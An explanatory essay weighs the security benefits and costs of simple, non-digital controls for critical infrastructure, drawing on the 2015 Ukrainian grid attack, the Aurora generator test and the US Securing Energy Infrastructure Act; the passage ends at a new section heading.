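# Keeping critical systems simple: what it protects against and what it costs

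## What it means to keep a system simple, and why people argue for it

Power grids, waterworks, nuclear reactors and railways depend on control equipment, the devices that trip a breaker, open a valve or stop a train. For much of the twentieth century these devices were mechanical or electrical, and each did one job. Over the past fifty years or so, operators have replaced many of them with computers and connected the computers to one another, and some now let artificial intelligence choose the settings. Some engineers and policymakers want the most critical equipment kept simpler than this, or returned to simpler designs. They point out that an attacker who gets into a system can make it do anything it is capable of doing, and so can a fault in its own software. Others reply that simple equipment fails too, that it takes more people to run, and that automation prevents outages and deaths.

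### One pump

One example of a critical system is a pump that empties a sewage well at the low end of a town. If the pump stops for long, the well overflows into the street, but if it runs while the well is empty, it overheats and breaks.

The old way to control a sewage pump is with a float switch. The float rises with the sewage and starts the motor at a set height, then stops it when the level drops. The pump runs unattended, but nobody at the office can tell whether it is working, and somebody has to drive out and move the float to change the starting level. An intruder would also have to go to the site, where cutting the cable or smashing the switch would disable only that pump.

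Suppose the owner replaces the float switch with a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. The pump can now start before the morning peak, take turns with a second pump so that both wear evenly, and wait between starts so that the motor stays cool. The owner can change any of this in minutes by loading a new program, but so can anybody else who can plug in a laptop. The next visitor would easily notice a cut cable, but a program with the waiting time removed looks like any other until the motor burns out. Intruders do not need to come in person if they can infect the laptop that a maintenance contractor carries from station to station.

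Now the owner, who has fifty such stations, connects their PLCs to a control room. Operators there use a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system to monitor and control equipment at many sites. One operator can see all fifty wells on a screen, learn of a stopped pump within a minute or so and restart it from her desk. In a storm, she can hold back the flow at some stations to relieve others. An intruder who steals her password or finds a flaw in the software can do everything she can, from another country and to all fifty stations on the same night. The intruder may also be able to falsify the readings so that the wells look normal to her.

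The last addition is an AI controller. A model trained on years of rainfall, electricity prices and well levels sets the speed of every pump and adjusts it as new data come in. The owner's electricity bill falls, and the wells are nearly empty when a storm arrives, although nobody wrote a rule to empty them beforehand. But intruders can now make the model issue a harmful order without logging in to the pumps, by tampering with the rainfall forecast or a few level readings. The model may also issue a harmful order without any intruder, in weather unlike any in its training data.

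People tend to call each of these pumps smarter than the one before. "Smarter" covers four properties that an engineer can choose separately. Programmability is the degree to which new instructions can change what a device does without new hardware. Connectivity is the set of links over which the device exchanges data. Authority is the range of physical actions that a controller, a person or an AI system can order. Adaptiveness means that the device's behaviour changes with the data it receives, without anyone programming the change.

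A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. The PLC with no network is programmable but not connected. A sensor that radios the level to the office and accepts no commands is connected but has no authority. An AI model that prints a pumping schedule each morning, for an operator to follow or throw away, is adaptive but also has no authority. Engineers can also reduce a system's authority without changing anything else about it. If an electrician wires a thermal cut-out in series with the motor, the circuit breaks when the motor overheats, whatever program the PLC is running and whoever wrote it. The cut-out is a non-programmable safeguard, meaning a mechanical, analogue or hard-wired device that enforces a limit and that no software can change.

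The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes operational technology, or OT, in its 2023 guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as every point on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the float switch, this means a door and a cable. For the networked pump, it also includes the modem, the operator's password, the contractor's laptop and the firm that supplies the software updates. Attack surface and authority are easy to confuse, but owners can reduce either without the other. For example, a system with a single entry point is still dangerous if whoever gets through it can stop fifty pumps.

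Isolation is the practice of cutting a system off from other networks, either permanently or in an emergency. An air gap is isolation with no network link at all, though the contractor's laptop still crosses it each time the contractor brings it on site. A milder measure is the data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines as a device that allows data to travel in one direction only. Commercial versions usually add software. NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes hardware that is physically unable to send anything back to the source network, combined with software that copies databases to the receiving side. With a diode at the pump station, the control room can see the level, but nobody outside can send the pump a command. The operator can't either, and has to send a van when the pump stops.

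In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack disables several supposedly separate components at once, as when fifty PLCs of the same make all have the same flaw. A safe state is a condition operators can put a system into without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in one. The sewage pump has no lasting safe state, because leaving it off eventually causes an overflow and leaving it on burns out the motor. Simplicity can go further where a safe state exists, because a very simple device can force the system into it and the owner can sort out the rest later. Without a safe state, something has to keep doing the work properly during the attack.

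### The argument for leaving things out

The argument for simplicity goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing the mechanisms that control access to shared computers. The first, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that engineers give this advice about everything, but they had a particular reason for applying it to access control. A mistake that opens an unwanted way in does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper ways in. Operators will notice a pump that fails to start, but a programmable logic controller (PLC) that obeys commands from anyone may work perfectly for twenty years. To find such a fault, people have to read the software line by line and examine the hardware, which they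 can only do when the system is small.

Other principles on the list also apply to the pump. Least privilege holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Least common mechanism holds that designers should minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on, which anticipates the concern about common-cause failures. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished features that prevent mistakes from features that stop a person who means harm, a distinction later writers relied on. They wrote that a safeguard someone can deliberately bypass may be excellent against accidents but has little value against deliberate harm.

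"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) applies economy of mechanism only to the protection machinery, the part that checks permissions. A designer can follow the principle by putting a small, well-inspected guard around a large and complicated system, so the paper is not an argument for float switches. It also presents its principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one needs a careful second look, after which the designer may decide that the problem does not matter.

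The step from simple guards to simple systems is clearer in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (Danzig, 2014). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its executive summary, which appears in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, begins with what Danzig calls a security paradox, that the features that make digital systems useful also make them unsafe. Links between machines let people work together, but they also let intruders in. Concentrating data and control makes an operation more efficient but increases what a single successful attack can steal or subvert. Complexity adds flaws along with new abilities, and it makes intrusions harder to spot. A machine that responds readily to instructions will also respond to a small malicious change. And when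 users can act without a chain of approvals, nobody else has to agree to a harmful action, so an operator who can restart fifty pumps from her desk can also shut them all down.

If that is right, better defences can only partly solve the problem, because the weakness is part of what the owner paid for. Danzig wanted to keep the defences because he thought they help. But he also thought that they can never be complete, and that buyers will choose less security than they could have because it costs money and is inconvenient. So he proposed that for some systems the government should give up part of the benefit, an approach he called abnegation. FCW's *Former Navy secretary calls for minimalist approach to IT security* (2014) gives the central principle, that critical systems should have cyber capabilities "no more extensive than required to perform their core mission". His example was the office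 printer, which also scans, faxes and connects to other devices over links that many of its owners have never heard of.

Besides stripping systems down, he wanted people and other non-digital elements placed inside critical processes, a variety of digital alternatives, and systems that lose their functions gradually instead of all at once. He meant the approach only for the few systems whose weakness could leave the United States unwilling to make, or unable to carry out, a decision fundamental to its security, and he asked the government not to regulate the rest.

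In *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That*, Danzig (2015) argued that digital control gives previously independent processes a common point of failure and lets an attacker coordinate damage among them. For this reason, he argued, it undermines standard safety and reliability analysis. An engineer who knows how often each of fifty pumps breaks down can calculate how often ten will break down together, but only if the breakdowns are independent.

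In *A Rubicon* (2018), written for the Hoover Institution, computer security specialist Daniel Geer argues that people run a risk wherever they depend on something, even indirectly, and that complexity hides how many things they depend on. His central argument is about the engineer's usual remedy of installing a spare, which works very well against wear and accident. If a controller fails on one day in a thousand, and its twin fails independently just as often, both will be down on about one day in a million. That calculation doesn't hold against an intelligent opponent, because an attack that disables one controller will disable its twin a moment later. Safety engineers have a way to calculate such shared failures, but they developed it for accidents. To protect against an intelligent opponent, the second mechanism needs to be of a different kind and have no way of failing in common with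 the first.

Geer makes a stronger claim, that redundancy adds to risk when the opponent is intelligent. This is true only in some cases, depending on what each controller has the authority to do, and Geer does not distinguish between them. If an intruder has to disable both controllers to stop the pump, an identical second controller gives no protection but does no harm. If either controller can start the pump and run it dry, the second controller adds risk because it gives an intruder another device through which to do so.

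He writes that manual mechanisms almost never share a way of failing with one another, that software mechanisms almost always do, and that society is steadily replacing manual mechanisms with software. Manual mechanisms are often inefficient, but he calls this "a cheap price to pay for robustness and resilience". He also argues for keeping the valves, switches and paper procedures that still exist, because they are already paid for and a country that let them decay could not afford to rebuild them. He expects the danger to be hard to notice. As defenders fix the known weaknesses, serious failures become rarer, so people conclude that the system is safe and depend on it more. He therefore backed a Senate bill, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, that favoured analogue and disconnected controls for the most critical infrastructure.

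Geer was even stricter about adaptiveness. He thought nobody should trust a machine-learned algorithm unless people can ask on demand why it made a given decision and get a useful answer. For the pump, this standard would allow a model whose schedule an engineer can question, but not one that simply sets the speeds.

The most recent restatement of the argument, Micah Steffenson's *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, starts from the speed at which AI systems now find flaws in software. It cites the AI company Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and web browser. Steffenson is hardly neutral, because he works at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has promoted this kind of redesign for more than a decade. His version is the most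 moderate, since it does not call for disconnecting systems wholesale. He wants engineers to identify the functions that cannot be allowed to fail and to put the worst outcomes beyond the reach of any digital command, so that even a brilliant attack does limited damage. The thermal cut-out on the pump motor does this while the pump stays online.

### What simplicity costs

None of these writers claims that digital control was a mistake from the start. Steffenson says operators connected everything because it was cheap and efficient, and Danzig's slides open with the ways digital systems make infrastructure more resilient. These systems show operators what is happening, help people coordinate a response and move equipment to where it is needed, and make it easier to diagnose faults and test repairs in simulation. Storms are far more common than cyberattacks, and a town with fifty connected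 pumps can handle a storm better than one that relies on fifty float switches.

If an inspection takes half an hour, including driving, visiting fifty stations once a day takes twenty-five hours of work, or about three people full-time, while the connected town needs one operator at a screen. With one visit a day, a pump that stops at a random moment stays stopped for twelve hours on average before anyone finds out. Electricity also costs more, because a float switch cannot delay pumping until the cheaper night hours. Armed forces face the same trade-off on a larger scale. CNAS (2016), Danzig's own think tank, described militaries that use almost no digital technology as hard to command beyond the horizon and slow or unable to move large amounts of data.

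More people also means more human error. Somebody working a pump by hand at four in the morning will sooner or later leave it running or close the wrong valve, and much automation exists because of such mistakes. Geer cites studies of airline pilots, whose manual skill fades once the autopilot does most of the flying, so they are least able to take over when the situation is difficult. He sees this as a reason to keep people in practice. An owner could as well conclude from the same studies that staff mostly couldn't carry out a manual fallback, the plan to run the equipment by hand when its automatic controls fail or nobody trusts them. Geer's remedy is an analogue option that people exercise continuously. That probably works, but it means deliberately and regularly running the plant the slow way, with trained staff whom the automation was supposed to make unnecessary. He calls the price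 cheap, but it includes their wages, and he gives no figure for it.

Old equipment also costs money to keep, even when it is already paid for. Relay contacts corrode, springs lose their tension and floats clog with grease. Manufacturers stop making the parts, and the technicians who knew how to calibrate them retire. An owner who keeps a mechanical controller for thirty years has to stockpile spares or have them made one at a time, and at some point the simple device may become less reliable than its modern replacement for reasons unrelated to attacks.

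A more awkward objection is that simple equipment is often simple because it lacks security features. Much OT dates from a time when only people on site could reach it, so its designers saw no need for it to check who was sending commands. Modbus, a protocol that the manufacturer Modicon published in 1979 and that plants all over the world still use, has no authentication in its original form, so a device that receives a well-formed command to open a valve will open it. This is tolerable if the equipment is isolated in a locked building. But owners have connected much of it to networks, and an old, simple controller with a modern connection is worse than either a float switch or an up-to-date PLC that requires a cryptographic signature with each command.

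Saltzer and Schroeder's list of eight principles contains this difficulty. Another principle on it, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access for authority, which takes keys, lists of users and a way to withdraw permission from somebody who has left. Adding these checks to an old controller makes it more complicated, but the town should still add them. Complexity should therefore be judged by what it does. Code that verifies a command and code that lets the pump report to the manufacturer's marketing department both add complexity, but only the second fails Danzig's test of the core mission.

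That test is hard to apply. The pump's core mission is to keep sewage off the street, and most engineers would count an alarm that tells the office when the pump has stopped as part of that mission. The alarm needs a connection. Remote restart cuts an overflow from twelve hours to two minutes, but it also lets an intruder stop the pump. People can describe nearly any function as essential or as a convenience, depending on whether they already like automation, so Danzig's rule only settles cases once somebody has estimated what harm each function prevents and what risk it adds. Danzig partly recognised this, writing that the trade-offs would call for a new breed of officials and officers who understand both the operations and the technology.

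Some critics reject the premise that digital technology and automation make infrastructure vulnerable. According to WaterISAC, through which American water utilities share information on threats, the former National Security Agency director Michael Rogers and Dave Weinstein argue that infrastructure is vulnerable because attackers know the terrain better than defenders do. If so, owners should map their networks better and monitor them more closely, which means more software and more sensors. Weinstein was chief security officer of Claroty, a company that sells such monitoring, so readers may discount the claim a little. It still has some merit, because many utilities could not list every device on their networks, and they would need that list before they could simplify them.

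This argument does not answer Danzig and Geer, however. An attacker abroad may know everything about the station with the float switch and still be unable to do anything to it, because knowledge of the terrain decides who wins only when the equipment is on a network. The two remedies also conflict less than they seem to, because a data diode lets defenders watch the equipment as closely as they like without giving anyone a path for commands. The defenders would lose remote control, which would be unacceptable for some equipment.

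### Whether manual mechanisms fail together

Geer's case for manual mechanisms depends on his claim that they almost never share a failure mode. He offers this more or less as an observation, so it is worth testing against the example of the pumps.

Geer's claim holds up well for the float switches, though not perfectly. Fifty floats from one factory may share a bad seal, and a hard frost can stick many of them in one night. But these are accidents that a remote attacker cannot cause. This is a weaker claim than Geer's, but it is enough to support his argument.

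If the town keeps its PLCs and leaves the old float switches in place as a backup, the floats need to be able to start the motor through their own circuit, with no way for the PLC to hold it off. A float that relies on the PLC to start the motor gives no protection against an attack on the PLC. Even with separate circuits, both depend on the same motor and power supply, so a blackout stops them together.

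The claim is harder to defend when the fallback is people. Suppose the town has removed the floats and plans to send crews if the network goes down. In dry weather a well fills in, say, four hours, and it takes forty minutes to drive to a station and pump it out by hand, so one person can keep up with six wells. That is more than enough for a single failed station, so the plan will look good in any exercise that tests only one. But if all fifty stations fail at once, the town needs nine people on duty around the clock. If it has four, they can keep up with twenty-four wells, and the other twenty-six overflow. The fallback fails at many stations together because they share a crew, and an attacker who disables all fifty pumps at once can cause this failure without knowing that they do.

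In heavy rain the wells might fill in an hour rather than four, and one person could then keep up with only one and a half of them, or fewer if the low streets are flooded. Geer's reasoning about spare controllers applies here too, because an intelligent opponent who can't cause a storm can still read the forecast and wait for one. They could also wait for a public holiday, or a week when half the crew has influenza. Engineers usually treat a storm and an equipment failure on the same night as a rare coincidence, but an attacker can make them happen together by choosing the night.

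This suggests that "manual" covers two different things in Geer's essay. One is a simple automatic device such as the float switch, which works without anyone having to travel to the site, and fifty of them can run at once as well as one can. The other is a person with a key to the pump house, who can handle surprises that a float switch can't but can only be at one site at a time. Where a simple device can do the job, it is the better backup against an attack on many sites, and crews can then go where judgement is needed.

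A dispatcher will still have to tell the crews where to go, and this part of the manual fallback may itself depend on electronics. Forty years ago the dispatcher would have used the town's own radio or a telephone line powered by the exchange. Today she is likely to ring the crews' mobile phones, read the addresses off a computer and open the pump-house doors with an electronic pass. The phones depend on software the town does not control, and on masts whose batteries may last only a few hours after the mains supply fails. A town that plans to rely on its crews would do well to give them radios, paper maps and metal keys.

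## The Ukrainian blackouts and the American search for non-digital controls

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first power cut publicly traced to a cyberattack. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. Several American senators concluded that their own grid, which was more automated, might also need some non-digital controls.

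### The attack of December 2015

All three were distribution companies, which take power from the high-voltage transmission network and deliver it to homes and businesses. The power passes through substations, where circuit breakers connect and disconnect the lines. Dispatchers at the three companies could open and close many of these breakers from a screen. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing information on threats, traces how the attackers gained the same ability.

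Employees opened emailed Word and Excel files and clicked to allow macros, small programs inside the documents. The macros installed the BlackEnergy 3 malware. The attackers then collected passwords on the office network and used them to enter the control network through the companies' virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that staff use to work remotely. The VPNs apparently required only a password. The attackers seem to have had access for more than six months before the blackout, long enough to learn the three companies' different control systems. SANS and E-ISAC saw no code that exploited a software flaw; the attackers used the macros, the remote-access tools and finally the dispatchers' own screens much as their makers had intended.

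At Kyivoblenergo, which supplies the region around Kyiv, breakers began to open at about 3:35 p.m., and 30 substations lost their connection. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which US government investigators compiled from interviews with staff, reports that the attacks on the three companies came within half an hour of one another. Several attackers were operating the breakers at once. Phil Tonkin, who worked at the utility National Grid at the time, writes in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that operators had to watch their own cursors move across the screen and open breakers. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations across all three companies but think the figure is low, which it must be if Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30.

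The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They ran KillDisk, a program that erased files and left computers unable to start. They overwrote the software in the converters that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so dispatchers could not have reclosed the breakers remotely even with working computers. They scheduled some servers' backup power supplies to switch off, and they flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls.

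To cause the blackout, someone had to send commands to open the breakers, although some early accounts blamed the malware itself. Wiping a control room's computers does not cut power, because a closed breaker stays closed even when nobody is monitoring it. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* cites first-hand experience of many SCADA systems going down without any customer losing power. The intruders therefore needed both a way in and the dispatchers' authority to operate breakers, which covered dozens of substations at a time.

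Staff switched the substations from automatic to manual mode, went to the sites and reclosed the breakers. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all 80,000 of its affected customers by 6:56 p.m., and according to SANS, restoration across the companies took three to six hours. But all three companies were still running under constraints when CISA published its account two months later.

The blackout was small by industry standards, affecting 225,000 customers in a country of more than 40 million people (Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security, 2016). The facts are fairly well established, although the American team relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently. Members of the SANS team saw some of that evidence. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

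### Why the crews succeeded

The crews had an easier job than those who would have to empty sewage wells by hand, because a breaker needs closing only once. If a crew took forty minutes to reach a substation and reclose its breakers, it could restore five substations between 3:35 and 6:56, and six crews could have restored Kyivoblenergo's thirty. The forty minutes is a guess, but a regional company would run out of people only if it needed many times more crews than that. After the power was restored, some staff had to stay at the substations because dispatchers could no longer monitor or control the equipment remotely.

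Manual operation was also possible because, according to E&E News, the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. Fairley, in *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, credits the quick recovery to the grid's relatively limited automation. But SANS and E-ISAC think the automation the companies did have attracted the attackers, because it let dispatchers open breakers remotely at a number of substations. A company with no remote control would have escaped this attack, but it would have had to send a crew after every ordinary fault.

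A second attack hit the grid in Kyiv in December 2016. Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill* reported that an executive of Ukrenergo, the state grid company, told Reuters the attack cut off 200 megawatts. Power was out for little more than an hour, no longer than the year before, although the attackers had better tools. Dragos, an industrial security company, describes software that could send commands directly to substation equipment using its own protocols, so the attackers didn't have to take over a dispatcher's mouse. Two outages are a small sample, but they suggest that when an attack leaves the breakers and transformers intact, the length of the outage depends mostly on how quickly people who know what to do can reach them.

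Operators' knowledge of what to do is harder to preserve than a manual switch. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Taking over when the automation fails is usually one of those tasks. By then the operator may be as out of practice as the airline pilots Geer mentions, and the work demands more skill than usual.

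Bainbridge meant mental skills as well as manual ones. An operator who controls a process all day knows what state it is in and what it will probably do next. Somebody who takes over suddenly has to work this out first, and may not have time. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their job by running it manually, but their successors would never have done so. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Simulators help, but nobody can program them with unforeseen faults.

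She was writing about control rooms and similar workplaces, and a breaker is simpler than a chemical process. Anyone can learn to work the handle in an afternoon, but it is harder to know which breaker to close, in what order, and whether the line can carry the load. When power returns after some hours off in December, all the heaters in a district start at once, and closing too many lines together can trip them again. Suzanne Spaulding of the US Department of Homeland Security credited the recovery to people who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Ukraine had such people in 2015. A company that had retired them ten years earlier could have taken far longer to restore power, even with every manual switch in good order.

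The evidence on whether utilities elsewhere could do the same is mostly opinion rather than measurement. SANS warned at the time that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Tom Fanning, then the chief executive of the American utility Southern Company, said the industry could run manually because it used to. By Bainbridge's argument, that is poor evidence, since the people who used to do it may have left. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control was easier to maintain in one small region than for a utility spread across several states.

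The closest thing to a test was a review of nine unnamed American utilities by the federal energy regulator and the industry's reliability body, which E&E News described in 2016. All nine had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but the reviewers wrote 102 pages on ways to improve them. Plans are weaker evidence than an exercise in which a company switches off its SCADA system and operates without it through a winter evening.

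Michael Assante, one of the SANS investigators, asked how a utility that had survived such an attack would know that no other malware was hiding in its equipment. Until it knows, it cannot return control to its computers. Overtime can cover a few hours of manual operation, but the utility may have to keep it up for weeks. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or four or five employees after allowing for holidays, so thirty substations would need about 140.

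### A generator, and a box that cannot be reprogrammed

Manual restoration worked in Ukraine because the main electrical equipment survived. Assante had already shown that remote commands could destroy equipment. After serving as a naval intelligence officer and then as security chief of a large electricity company, he moved to Idaho National Laboratory in 2005 to convince a doubtful industry of the danger. In 2007 he led the Aurora test there, in which his team destroyed a diesel generator by sending commands to the relays that connected it to the grid. Fairley gives the cost as two million dollars and calls the test the first demonstration that remote signals could destroy an industrial machine.

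The test relied on a basic property of alternating current. The voltage on the American grid rises and falls sixty times a second, and a connected generator turns in step with it. If a breaker disconnects the generator, its engine has less to push against and speeds up, so its voltage drifts out of step with the grid's. Suppose the two frequencies differ by *f* cycles per second. After *t* seconds the angle between them is

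δ = 360° × *f* × *t*

and if both sides have the same peak voltage *V*, the peak voltage across the open breaker is

2*V* × sin(δ/2).

When the generator and the grid are in step, δ is zero, there is no voltage across the breaker, and it can close without a jolt. If their frequencies differ by one cycle per second, they are exactly opposed after half a second, and the breaker has twice the normal voltage across it. If it closes then, a very large current flows and forces the heavy rotor back towards step with the grid, which jolts the shaft and couplings. After a few such shocks, the Idaho generator threw off parts and filled with smoke.

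Engineers knew about this hazard long before 2007, and they fit relays that prevent a breaker from closing when the two sides are out of step. But many of these relays are now small computers, and an intruder who can change their settings may be able to remove the protection. Sending a crew to close breakers by hand does not help a town whose pumps have broken shafts, and large pumps and generators can take months to replace.

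*The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, published two months before the Ukrainian blackout, argued that utilities had to prepare for adversaries who would get into their most critical systems whatever the defences, and should therefore isolate the most critical equipment from the control networks. Assante wrote it with Tim Roxey, who ran the threat-sharing programme at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the industry's reliability body, and Andrew Bochman, a strategist at Idaho National Laboratory. They said that each major piece of grid equipment had acquired hundreds of supporting digital devices, with parts from countless suppliers and software more complicated than the hardware. They praised the reliability of the old analogue relays and recalled a man named Fred, who slept at the substation and changed a setting when somebody told him to. For the most important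 components, they wanted either more people doing Fred's job or controls that nobody could reach from outside.

Stationing someone like Fred at every substation would be expensive. Roxey's prototype aims to do a small part of his job. It is a box about the size of two stacked packs of cards that sits between the control system and the switches feeding a rotating machine, such as a city's water pump. A large pump motor keeps spinning for a while after it loses power, and as it slows, its fading voltage drifts out of step with the grid's. A simple circuit in the box monitors the grid's alternating current. When the control system sends a command to reconnect the pump, the box blocks it if the pump would come back out of step. The box has no network connection and no program to change, so an intruder who has taken over every computer in the utility still cannot make it let the command through.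 Fairley reports Roxey's explanation that tampering with the box requires physical access to it.

This works because reconnecting a machine badly out of step is never right, so a circuit can always block the command without information about who sent it or why. The Ukrainian attackers opened breakers, which is harder to block because breakers have to open many times a year, whenever there is a short circuit or a crew needs to work safely on a line. A dispatcher's order to open is electrically identical to an intruder's, and a circuit that blocked both would cause fires and electrocute people.

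Robert Lee, who founded Dragos and helped investigate the 2015 attack, made much the same distinction in Power Magazine. He fully supported keeping unnecessary code out of sensitive equipment and thought analogue devices were excellent protection against attacks like Aurora. But he said utilities would still need conventional cybersecurity against attackers who misuse the system's own functions, as they did in Ukraine. So a device like Roxey's would not have prevented the blackout, even though the blackout did more than anything else to publicise such devices.

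Engineers could have limited the damage in Ukraine in other ways. SANS and E-ISAC suggest giving each workstation control over only part of the network, so that one could open the breakers in the east and another those in the west. An intruder on one workstation could then black out at most half the area, though the intruders in Ukraine had months to prepare and might well have taken over both. SANS and E-ISAC also warn that a blocked attacker may bypass the workstation and send commands straight to the equipment, which would then need to check where commands come from.

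Roxey's box also has a drawback in that a fault in its circuit could stop a pump from restarting when a city needs water, and a technician has to visit to find the fault. A utility also can't buy one model for everything. A spokesperson for Idaho National Laboratory, which was developing similar "disrupters", told Power Magazine that each had to match the physics of the system it protected. Utilities therefore have a reason to start with the few machines whose loss would be worst.

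### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

In June 2016 Angus King, an independent senator from Maine, and colleagues on the Senate intelligence committee introduced a bill to have the national laboratories study such ideas. A leading co-sponsor was Jim Risch of Idaho, where the laboratory is. His office argued that the Ukrainian attack could have been worse if the country had not still been operating its grid with manual technology. Geer backed this bill.

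The usual complaint about the bill was that it would make the grid dumber, as the headline of Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* suggests. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence a step backward and wanted utilities to patch their systems and write safer code. Eric Spiegel, who ran the American business of the equipment maker Siemens, said that a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts but conceded that it gave attackers more ways in. In Archer's *“Retro” ideas for the smart grid spark controversy*, Nigel Stanley of the testing company TÜV Rheinland objected that relying on people would be costly and that utilities might struggle to find qualified ones. Tenable and Siemens sell the modern alternatives, and Idaho National Laboratory stood to gain research money from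 the bill.

The Ukrainian case partly supports Thomas. Two-factor authentication on the VPNs would have made the stolen passwords much less useful, and someone monitoring the control network might have noticed the intruders during their six months of access. But SANS and E-ISAC point out that allowing only approved programs to run, a popular defence, would not have stopped the final stage, because the attackers were using approved programs. They also expected the same attackers to adapt. Better security would probably have defeated this attack, but Assante was concerned about an opponent with the money and patience to get past such security.

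Rob Manning of the industry's Electric Power Research Institute had a more practical objection. He told Power Magazine that the grid had become far more complex since analogue controls ran it, and that newer technology had made it more reliable and enabled it to use renewable energy and adjust customers' demand. He said analogue devices would compromise all of this in some way, and he did not know how anyone would insert them without unintended consequences. FCW (2016) quoted Gib Sorebo, a security strategist at the contractor Leidos, who worried that operators would be unable to monitor the parts of the grid that switched to analogue controls. He favoured using them only for critical elements where the economic loss would be small.

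Manning's objection is stronger against replacing digital controls than against adding something simple beside them. With Roxey's box in place, the utility can still control and monitor its pump by computer, unless it tries to reconnect the pump out of step. Speaking for Idaho National Laboratory, which hoped to do the research, Stacey (2016) nevertheless told a Senate hearing in *Statement of Mr Brent J Stacey* that returning to large-scale manual control was "unfeasible", given what automation did for renewable energy, rural service and costs. He presented the bill as a chance to test protections for the few most dangerous weaknesses, with advanced technology among the possible solutions.

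In reply to the critics, Risch's press secretary likewise told Archer that nothing in the bill was mandatory and that it would not direct companies to adopt any particular solution. This was correct, but the critics' version had a basis in a press release from King's office, which said the research would examine ways to replace automated systems with "low-tech redundancies" such as manual procedures. King's office did not answer when Archer asked for clarification.

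The bill took three and a half years to become law. It got no further than a hearing in 2016, and its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2017. The Senate passed it in December 2018, but the companion bill stayed in committee in the House. The sponsors tried again in 2019 by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved the defence bill by 377 votes to 48, according to SecurityWeek's *Bill to Protect U.S. Energy Grid From Cyberattacks Passes With NDAA*. The defence bill became law on 20 December 2019, with the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act as section 5726.

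The law, whose text CustomsMobile reproduces, required the Secretary of Energy to set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories with energy companies that volunteered. The programme was to look for new classes of vulnerability and evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built controls and physical controls. Only companies where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects were eligible. A working group of at least ten members from government, industry and research was to assess the results and write a national strategy for what the law calls cyber-informed engineering. Congress authorised 10 million dollars for the pilot and 1.5 million for the working group and the reports, though an authorisation does not itself provide the money. The law gave no agency power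 to issue new regulations, and it protected companies from lawsuits over taking part or declining to.

The Department of Energy formed the working group as a task force, with people from 35 organisations. The department's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) describes what they produced. They defined twenty categories of vulnerability in industrial control systems, and a widely used public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses added three entries that draw on them. They compiled a searchable table of more than 75 security standards because companies struggled to tell which applied to them. They also drafted a reference design for the networks that control electrical equipment, which an international standards body was to develop further.

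The strategy, released in June 2022, calls for engineers to consider cyberattacks from the moment they conceive a system, as they already consider storms and worn bearings, and to use physical design to block an attack or limit its consequences. A Roxey box, a stronger pump shaft and a better password system would all fit that description, and the choice of protection is left to the engineer. The strategy applies to any physical system with digital connections, so it covers far more equipment than the few critical machines Assante and his co-authors had in mind. Its recommendations concern education, shared knowledge and the design of existing and future infrastructure. The Department of Energy has since worked with Idaho National Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory to put the approach into practice. Idaho National Laboratory has also developed a related method that starts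 from the worst consequences an attack could have.

Much less is public about the analogue controls the bill was known for. The main products the department lists are classifications, standards, reference designs and the strategy, none of which is a trial of a non-digital device. The law required a final report to Congress within two years of the first spending, including an analysis of how feasible each method was. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* page still described that report as "coming soon". The department may have sent Congress a version without publishing it, and the law keeps information that companies shared under the programme confidential. Either way, a utility deciding whether to put a non-programmable device on its largest pumps has no published results from the pilot to consult.

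## Safety shutdown systems in factories and nuclear plants

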